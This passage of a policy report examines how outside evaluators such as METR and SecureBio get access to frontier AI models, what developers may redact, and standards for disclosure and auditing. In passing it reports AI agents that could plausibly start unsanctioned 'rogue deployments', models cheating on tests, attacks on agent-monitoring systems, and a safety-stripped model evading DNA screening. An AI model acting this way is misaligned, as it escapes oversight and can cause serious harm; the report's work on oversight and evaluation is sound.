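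| Developer's risk threshold | | Critical threshold not met, in METR's view | METR did not aim to verify any threshold |

The Opus 5.5 summary covers time and payment better, while the Sol report is much better on what changes the developer could make to the text and which ones it made. METR could cover both subjects in either document by adding a few sentences. In the Sol report, it would also have to state whether OpenAI removed anything, because a removal can take out some of the evidence for a report's conclusions without changing the conclusions or the tone.

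## METR's Frontier Risk Report: what four companies could withhold

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published five weeks before the GPT-5.6 Sol report, covers the AI models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. None of the four companies could block its publication, whereas OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. But they could remove any non-public fact about themselves, and they could leave the project without the public learning that they had joined. METR disclosed both terms in a footnote to its summary.

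### How the arrangement worked

The report assesses companies rather than individual models, so its timing did not depend on a release. METR examined the period from 16 February to 16 March, and the work went roughly as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company answered METR's questionnaire and supplied other non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
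3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.
6. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 gives examples of the non-public information. The companies described incidents in which their models misbehaved, and said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR also learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

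METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

METR shared the draft in step 5 as a courtesy and did not need anyone's permission to publish. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. In effect, each company could review the whole report, but its approval was needed only for its own non-public facts. These terms were better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could also block conclusions that relied on such facts. But the Sol report came later, so METR had not secured the better terms for all its work.

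### The silent exit

A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the first piece of its own non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report. If METR followed the order it describes, a company could read METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay. METR would not have announced a withdrawal, so readers cannot tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked its private report. xAI, for example, could be absent because METR never invited it, because it declined or because it left.

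There is a reasonable case for offering this option. The process had no established template, so a company that gave METR access to its best internal model could not know what the result would look like. Some of the four might have refused to join if leaving would have drawn press coverage. METR says it made the offer because it needed strong working relationships with the companies.

An evaluator could publish a yearly count of blocked reports without revealing which models they covered. A count would work less well for silent exits, because there are so few frontier developers that "five started and four finished" would immediately lead people to guess which company left. Naming the participants at the start would be simpler, but then no company could leave unnoticed.

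A second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, would also make it harder to keep a withdrawal secret. A company that appeared in the first report but not the second could expect questions. Being able to leave without public notice therefore protects newcomers much more than it protects the original four.

### What the redaction summary statement tells readers

In a redaction summary statement near the start of the report, METR writes that, except where it noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement.

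Readers can infer that METR saw the information behind the unmarked redactions and thought its conclusions didn't depend on it. But they can't assume the companies removed little, because METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it didn't note any of these removals in the text. Companies could also have facts about themselves anonymised, so readers may know that something happened at one of the four without knowing which.

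The statement also can't cover information that a company never gave METR. A developer could have hidden a serious incident by leaving it out of the questionnaire, and there would have been nothing to redact.

Even an unbiased evaluator may judge the importance of removed details differently from its readers. Suppose, for illustration, that a company removes ten independent details, each of which multiplies the odds that some claim is true by 1.2. Someone who starts at even odds and sees all ten will be about 86% confident in the claim, because 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2. Removing only one detail would lower that confidence to about 84%. An evaluator who has seen all ten could therefore reasonably call each one unimportant, even though removing them all leaves a reader at 50%.

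This problem does not arise if METR considered the redactions together, which it may well have done, but the wording is unclear. Readers would have learned more from a count of each company's redactions and a rough description of their subjects.

### The first review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show more clearly what is missing. Anthropic writes a report on the risks from its models, and METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and then publishes its opinion. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

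The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), has an appendix that describes the process in detail. The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with its proposed redactions, and METR published its opinion on 28 October, ten weeks later. As well as the unredacted report, METR received:

- a draft review of the report by an internal Anthropic team;
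- sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests;
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy; and
- written and spoken answers to METR's questions.

Anthropic also allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4. Separate confidentiality agreements would often prevent evaluators from sharing their observations with each other like this.

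METR published the ten assumptions in its assurance checklist but not Anthropic's answers. In one that directly concerns the access terms, METR asks the developer to confirm that METR's access and information were reasonably sufficient to get performance comparable to the best the company had seen internally. A published "yes" to that question would be useful in any system card.

Anthropic changed one answer when METR asked for more detail. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. It then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may simply have made a mistake, but a reviewer who accepted its original checklist answer would have repeated it.

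METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It had completed only one interview by publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but METR reported the number, so readers can take that into account.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text.

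The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computation Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic described in the public version what it had shared on these points. Readers could therefore see where information was missing and read an outsider's opinion of the omissions, whereas the Frontier Risk Report mentions only the redactions METR considered highly relevant.

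Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. The informal understanding, as with the later Sol report, was that the company would check only for leaks.

### How the later reviews changed

An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. That is good for the report, but readers see only the final list, so they cannot tell exactly what METR caught.

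In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report that Anthropic revised. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the first review. In May it did the same for the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. This lets a company correct its errors without hiding them from readers.

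| Review published | What METR received | What readers learn about changes and redactions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, checklist answers, one interview | METR's opinion of the redactions |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | METR's comments on the redactions, and separate reviews of two versions |
| May 2026 | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Separate reviews of two versions |
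| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Whether Anthropic redacted the review, and whether the findings depended on what it removed |

The May review also shows how a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had no redactions to comment on, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out non-public evidence. Because omissions, unlike redactions, leave no visible gap in the text, a reviewer's opinion of the redactions is reassuring only if it also covers what the company chose to leave out.

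A case from November shows why this matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

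METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that the public sentence, though defensible, left out how close the estimate was to a figure Anthropic uses in deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

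The November review involved much more investigation than the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

### The terms METR now asks for

METR published its current approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review, cites this approach for two rights. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose:

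- whether Anthropic had used that power; and
- whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

The first right fills a gap in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR mentioned a redaction only if it was highly relevant. In a companion report on the pace of research at Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

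METR refuses payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflicts of interest that it could not resolve.

METR does not yet seem to require developers to give up control over the text. Anthropic could veto the review published on 20 October, six days after METR set out its approach, and in November it could edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. The parties may have agreed the October terms much earlier, since the risk report dates from August. The Mythos case suggests that METR asks for stronger rights in its deeper assessments than in its short pre-release tests.

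### Can an evaluator that needs access be candid?

METR admits that its relationships with the companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

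Holding back weak and irrelevant claims probably did little harm, since a careful author might cut them anyway. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies monitored its AI agents worst, and METR was one of the few organizations with the evidence to say.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR has about 35 employees and no authority over Anthropic, which can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors for being unpleasant. Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens worth a great deal of money and that some of its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship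 more than the company needs the evaluation.

The objection about tokens is the weaker one, because METR could probably buy them. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it also earns some income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model. Anthropic says that evaluators should not be operationally dependent on the company they evaluate, yet anyone who assesses its internal models depends on it for access.

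METR replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and that the pilot was a step towards a process others could repeat. It does not claim that the pilot provided robust accountability. METR's record gives its reply some support. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees, so the criticism had evidently not ended the relationship.

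But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May because other evidence showed that the risk was very low. In the reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and November 2026, it also agreed that the risk was low or very low. METR came closest to contradicting Anthropic in the November review, where it thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence that METR can criticise a company's reasoning and keep its access, but they cannot show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

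Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

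This answers Gyges better than a promise to be candid, but it needs the developer's cooperation. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement for the points they would most have wanted to check.

Developers could also publicly promise not to retaliate against evaluators with internal access, which would address the fear of losing that access. The EU code already forbids its signatories to retaliate against independent researchers who study released models and follow its rules. A company could still let an agreement lapse and give another reason, but it would have to do so in public if it had announced the agreement and its end date in advance.

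## Proposed standards for describing access: AEF-1 and access levels

METR has disclosed its terms in footnotes, appendices, tables and notes on independence, and it does not cover the same items every time. A common format would make tests easier to compare. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed an early format in *Audit Cards*, with six headings that include the auditor's identity, access to resources and mechanisms for review. They found that most existing reports left out crucial context such as conflicts of interest. AEF-1, a standard from December 2025, turns much of this context into minimum conditions with a checklist. A month later, Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale with three levels of access.

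### The AI Evaluator Forum and its conditions

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, puts the membership at twelve organizations, including METR and SecureBio. The speakers at the forum's launch in San Diego, listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, also included staff from the think tank RAND and from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Conrad Stosz, the first-named author of AEF-1, is a former acting director of CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

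Evaluators therefore wrote much of the standard they now apply to themselves. They know from experience which terms cause trouble, but they also have an incentive to favor conditions they can already meet.

The table below combines wording from AEF-1 with SecureBio's account of how it meets the standard.

| Subject | Condition | What the evaluator discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough to assess the characteristics under test | Model configurations, the access window, and any shortfall with its likely effect on the conclusions |
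| Independence | No organizational or financial control by the developer | Funding, relevant shareholdings and other conflicts of interest |
| Autonomy | The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and write-up | Its methods, tools and settings |
| Sensitive information | Redaction to protect hazardous information or intellectual property | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

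AEF-1's access condition calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access needed depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can train the model further, evaluators should be able to do the same.

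An evaluator with insufficient access can still publish, though SecureBio's version of the rules requires it to tell readers about the shortfall. This is sensible because a flawed test with a clear warning is usually more useful than no test. But the evaluator also decides what access was sufficient and completes the checklist for its own work, so most of the checking is left to readers. METR included a completed checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, which gives readers specific claims to check.

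### SecureBio's rules and its test of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* shows how one member applies the standard. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the product customers will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of a test and none from others, but payment never depends on the results. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove results because they are unfavourable.

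As written, these terms are better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions that relied on non-public information. SecureBio tested the same model for OpenAI. OpenAI may have given up that right in SecureBio's case, or kept it and informally agreed not to use it, as it did with METR. SecureBio's principles don't show which, because they describe its practice and do not quote its contracts.

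In the public summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test, SecureBio says it worked with several checkpoints and reports results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", along with a railfree version of it. The phrase "was stated to be" suggests that SecureBio relied solely on OpenAI's statement about how close this checkpoint was to the final product. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

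The result of the most worrying test, on evading DNA synthesis screening, depended on which version of the model was tested. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version evaded a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

The summary also makes clear that one result came later than the rest. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of safe prompts correctly. SecureBio deserves some credit for publishing a result unflattering to OpenAI, though it may have needed less permission to do so after the release.

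The summary is much weaker on the remaining terms. It omits how long the test lasted, whether OpenAI paid for it, and what power OpenAI had over the text. SecureBio's later report on GPT-6.2 Astra does give the dates. For a full account of the methods, the summary refers readers to a longer technical report. SecureBio's principles include a promise to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in all public-facing reports. That promise would be more useful if SecureBio also disclosed funding in the summary, since many people will read nothing else.

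### Conflicts of interest that the checklist misses

In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's rules on independence are full of loopholes. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are discussing a job there. Scientific journals normally cover past ties too. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

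Bak-Coleman reports that one contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had moved to METR from OpenAI, one of the four companies assessed, and that the report's checklist does not mention this. In another case Bak-Coleman cites, an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's later assessment of the company, and METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

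Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so the second case is less damaging than it sounds. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which plausibly covers job talks. But the first case suggests that evaluators may not volunteer information unless the checklist has a specific question about it. A question covering, say, the previous four years and any pending offers would fix most of this.

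Another gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly prohibit a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shareholding. AEF-1 requires that the developer whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its on-site assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the example shows only that control by a rival can arise.

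Bak-Coleman's hardest criticism to answer is that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. An evaluator can disclose a grant or a shareholding, but almost every evaluator hopes to test the next model, so disclosing that hope would not distinguish one report from another. The AI Evaluator Forum can do little about this with a checklist, but its later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers on-site evaluators, includes a demand for protection against interference by the companies.

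### Three levels of access

Under AEF-1, the evaluator judges how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues describe degrees of access in more detail, grading access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. They also grade four kinds of information (on training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards) as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and treat time separately. They combine these parts into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

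| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, output probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; custom training objectives; full access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training, claims about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Non-public tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
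| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the results |
| EU code's term | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

The last row links the levels to the three standards that can make access "appropriate" under the EU code. These links are the researchers' own interpretation, and they warn that using best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. They think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

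Suppose a test has one-word answers and the model gives the dangerous one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With black-box access, an evaluator needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With AL2 access to output probabilities, the evaluator could read that probability from a single query. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short test, though the advantage is smaller for long answers, which can express the same dangerous content in many different ways.

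Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as having longer testing windows than AL1, but the time row in their tables lists the same minimum of 20 business days for both, so a developer can move from AL1 to AL2 without giving evaluators more time. They also write that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design their own tests, although elsewhere they treat 20 business days as enough to do so.

Many real tests fall short of AL1, the lowest level on the scale. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra. The code defines best practice by what developers generally accept, yet Charnock and colleagues had found no frontier company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days, and several that gave far less. They took the 20-day figure from the code's appendix. AL1 may be a good minimum to aim for, but calling it best practice makes current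 practice sound better than it is. The scale would describe the field more accurately if it included a level below AL1.

### Where METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol falls

METR published an unusually detailed list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it a good trial of the scale.

| Part of the scale | What METR received | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought | AL1, apart from earlier checkpoints |
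| Training data | Not listed separately; the questionnaire may have covered it | Unclear |
| Deployment settings | Guide to the Codex harness | Part of AL1, and perhaps of AL3 |
| Internal tests | Benchmark scores and incidents of misbehaviour | At least AL1 |
| Safeguards | Some information about internal monitoring | Unclear |
| Time | Not stated | Unclear |

The test is probably closest to AL1, but no one can be sure unless METR publishes the test's length and more about the questionnaire. The guide to the harness is also hard to classify, because AL3 includes the architecture of the software around the model, and a setup guide could reveal a lot or very little of that architecture.

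Even a label assigned with confidence would leave out much about an evaluator's access. Suppose, to simplify, that model access and each of the four kinds of information get a grade from one to three, and that the level of a test is its lowest grade. Of the 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, one is AL3, 31 are AL2, and 211 are AL1. An evaluator with full access to activations but little information about the training data would get the same label as one with the minimum of everything.

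For example, METR and SecureBio both had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a railfree version. METR lists the raw chain of thought, but only the final checkpoint and the railfree version. SecureBio's summary mentions several checkpoints but not the chain of thought. Each evaluator's published list therefore lacks a different part of AL1. The missing checkpoints hardly mattered for METR's work, but without the chain of thought METR might have missed some of the model's cheating.

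This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' view that different forms of access are not substitutes for each other, and that developers need not offer the same level on every dimension. A backdoor, for instance, may be very hard to find through black-box queries however much documentation the evaluator has. They suggest using the taxonomy as a menu, which is probably also its best use in an access statement, with a level as a heading and the items listed below it.

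The levels also do not cover publication, so an AL1 evaluator could be free to publish everything while an AL3 evaluator spends three months studying a model's internals under a contract that lets the developer stop the report. AEF-1 handles publication better because it includes control over the write-up and an account of the effect of redactions.

Another omission is what the developer can see of the test. An evaluator that sends its questions through a company's interface normally reveals them to the company, which could then train later models to do well on them. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, compares scores on those with scores on the tasks it shares, and gives companies only summary statistics. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The pilot used special hardware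 and partly redacted code to keep each side's secrets from the other, but it still required some trust in Google. An evaluator could state in its access statement whether the developer saw the questions, since a good score is less convincing if it did.

### What government institutes want evaluators to publish

Governments have approached the problem through measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including UK AISI and CAISI. It completed its first guidance document, the NAAIMES (2026) *Best Practice Document*, around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. The document covers automated evaluations, and UK AISI presents it as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

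Canada's AI safety institute set out broader proposals in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the country's innovation ministry. Evaluators should share enough for others to:

- interpret the results accurately;
- use them in decisions about deployment;
- judge the quality and limits of the evaluation; and
- repeat it or reuse its methods, where feasible.

These purposes are a useful test of each access term. Readers need the model version to interpret a result, and a company deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know whether its version is the one tested. Knowing how long the test lasted helps readers judge its limits. Disclosing the developer's rights over publication fits these purposes less well, because readers can judge the effect of blocked reports only across a whole set of evaluations, and the Canadian list covers one evaluation at a time.

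The institutes have not settled what evaluators should withhold. UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and preventing others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, and it leaves open how to balance the two. It expects less of a problem with harmless abilities, such as performance on public benchmarks. It also leaves open how flexible a report template should be, because evaluations vary so much.

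Access terms are easier to disclose in a standard format. They rarely contain anything an attacker could use, and every test has a model version, a length and a contract, even though chemistry and cyber tests need different descriptions of their methods. The institutes could agree on a fixed template for these items while they continue to debate the rest.

They could also apply it to their own work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents by the institutes. Kenya had access to the models through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends that access terms be written and last several years, and that each participant receive model access and computing power directly rather than only through the institute in charge. Its questions about independence include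 whether a participant can publish, repeat and continue the evaluation. An institute that has to stop when the joint exercise ends cannot investigate a surprising result, even if nobody restricts what it publishes.

### Can disclosure justify trust?

Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone is not enough. They point out that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Much of the evidence about a model's safety has to stay confidential, and outsiders would often lack the expertise to interpret it. A reader who knew every term of an evaluation might still not be able to tell whether the developer had truthfully described its training methods to the evaluator.

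Their remedy is auditing. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against standards. The audits come in four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* calls for leading developers to seek AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year, by January 2027. An AAL-2 audit should reveal negligence, cherry-picked results, and differences between a company's policies and its behaviour. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, and requires auditors to work over years with access to all internal information.

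Access levels and assurance levels have similar names, but an access level describes what an evaluator received, while an assurance level describes how much a reader can rely on the audit's conclusion and which kinds of failure the audit could catch. An evaluator with AL3 access could study a model's internals in detail without learning anything about whether the company had hidden an unfavourable test.

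An example with invented figures shows the limits of what disclosure can contribute. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and an evaluator reports that it did not find it. Assume the evaluator never reports a capability that the model lacks.

| What the reader knows about the test | Chance of finding the capability if it exists | Remaining chance that the model has it |
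|---|---|---|
| Short test of the public version | 50% | 11% |
| Long test of a helpful-only version | 90% | 2.4% |
| The same long test, with a 10% chance that the developer supplied a misleading version | 81% | 4.5% |

Without the access terms, the reader does not know whether the first or the second row applies, and the remaining risk differs between them by a factor of more than four. The evaluator could remove this uncertainty by publishing one sentence. The objection by Brundage and colleagues applies most strongly to the third row. Publishing the terms would not reveal whether the developer had supplied a misleading version, and this suspicion nearly doubles the remaining risk. Reducing that risk requires someone who can inspect the company's systems and records.

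Auditing and disclosure therefore solve different problems, and it makes sense to start with disclosure because evaluators could publish their terms with the next model, if their contracts allowed it. Audits need qualified auditors and, for companies that won't volunteer, a law that goes further than the one in Illinois.

Audits will also need access statements of their own. Readers who rely on a label such as "AAL-2" are trusting the auditor instead of the developer, and they would reasonably want to know who paid the auditor, what it saw and what it could publish. Bak-Coleman found the conflicts described above in public sources, including a system card, company announcements and METR's disclosures. If those documents had been confidential, an independent critic would have had much less evidence.

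## Embedded assessments: publication terms for evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside a company can check things that a remote tester has to take on trust, such as how well the company monitors its own AI agents. It also learns much more that the company will not want published. When METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they could be sure of publishing the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public.

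### Why on-site work leaves more to redact

A developer knows what it has sent to a remote evaluator, so it can predict what might appear in the report, but it has less control over what evaluators learn in its offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues note that on-site evaluators may overhear conversations, notice systems outside the agreed scope, or hear worries that employees have not raised with management. They may also pick up unwritten know-how, such as how engineers approach security problems. A company that cannot list in advance what it will need to protect has a reason to ask for a broad right to redact.

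A developer may also worry about what evaluators write down, even if they never publish it, because a court could order the developer to hand it over in a lawsuit. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

On-site work also lets the developer restrict the material before anyone drafts a report. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, limits on copies taken off site, and rules for storing or reviewing evaluators' notes. These controls make it safer to show evaluators more, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that too much control over notes can undermine independence. An access statement for on-site work should therefore cover what the evaluators could take off site as well as what they could publish.

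In METR's first embedded assessment, in early 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, but only some METR staff received it, and their version was redacted. One safeguard that Charnock and colleagues propose is to have the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings, in case the evaluators have grown too close to their hosts. These restrictions weaken that safeguard because colleagues cannot fully check a report if they can read only part of it.

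Some findings became public later. METR's Frontier Risk Report described a bug that had left part of the agents' activity unmonitored and that Anthropic had fixed within a day of learning about it. For a flaw that can be fixed this quickly, a short delay in publication protects the company about as well as a redaction does.

### What the chief executives promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific commitment on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*,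 went a little further than the essay by calling the access "permanent". "Ongoing" access has no fixed end date, but a company can withdraw a unilateral commitment.

Amodei also gave a good reason for the change. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but in his words, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

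The essay proposes limits on what a developer may redact. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei would allow a company to remove four kinds of information:

- security-sensitive information;
- legally privileged information;
- commercially sensitive information; and
- other parties' confidential information.

It could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

These limits would rule out a plain cover-up, but a great deal of information could count as "commercially sensitive". Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the speed of Anthropic's own research on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The proposed limits would clearly allow that reason, so they might not have given readers any more of the evidence.

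That assessment began a month before the essay, on looser terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made. Amodei's limits would work best alongside that right, because readers cannot judge the reason for a redaction they do not know about.

Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei with a post on X committing OpenAI to employee-like access for independent evaluators. They describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the approach. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic summarises as including a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep the pledge, as Anthropic words it, without letting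 evaluators into its offices.

Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, includes them among five principles for frontier AI legislation.

### Who has started work, and on what terms

Six days after the September essay, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner under the commitment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and that the two companies still had many details to settle.

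Anthropic is paying Accenture, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported. This sits awkwardly with the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded work. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control;
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest; and
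- avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, as well as payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome.

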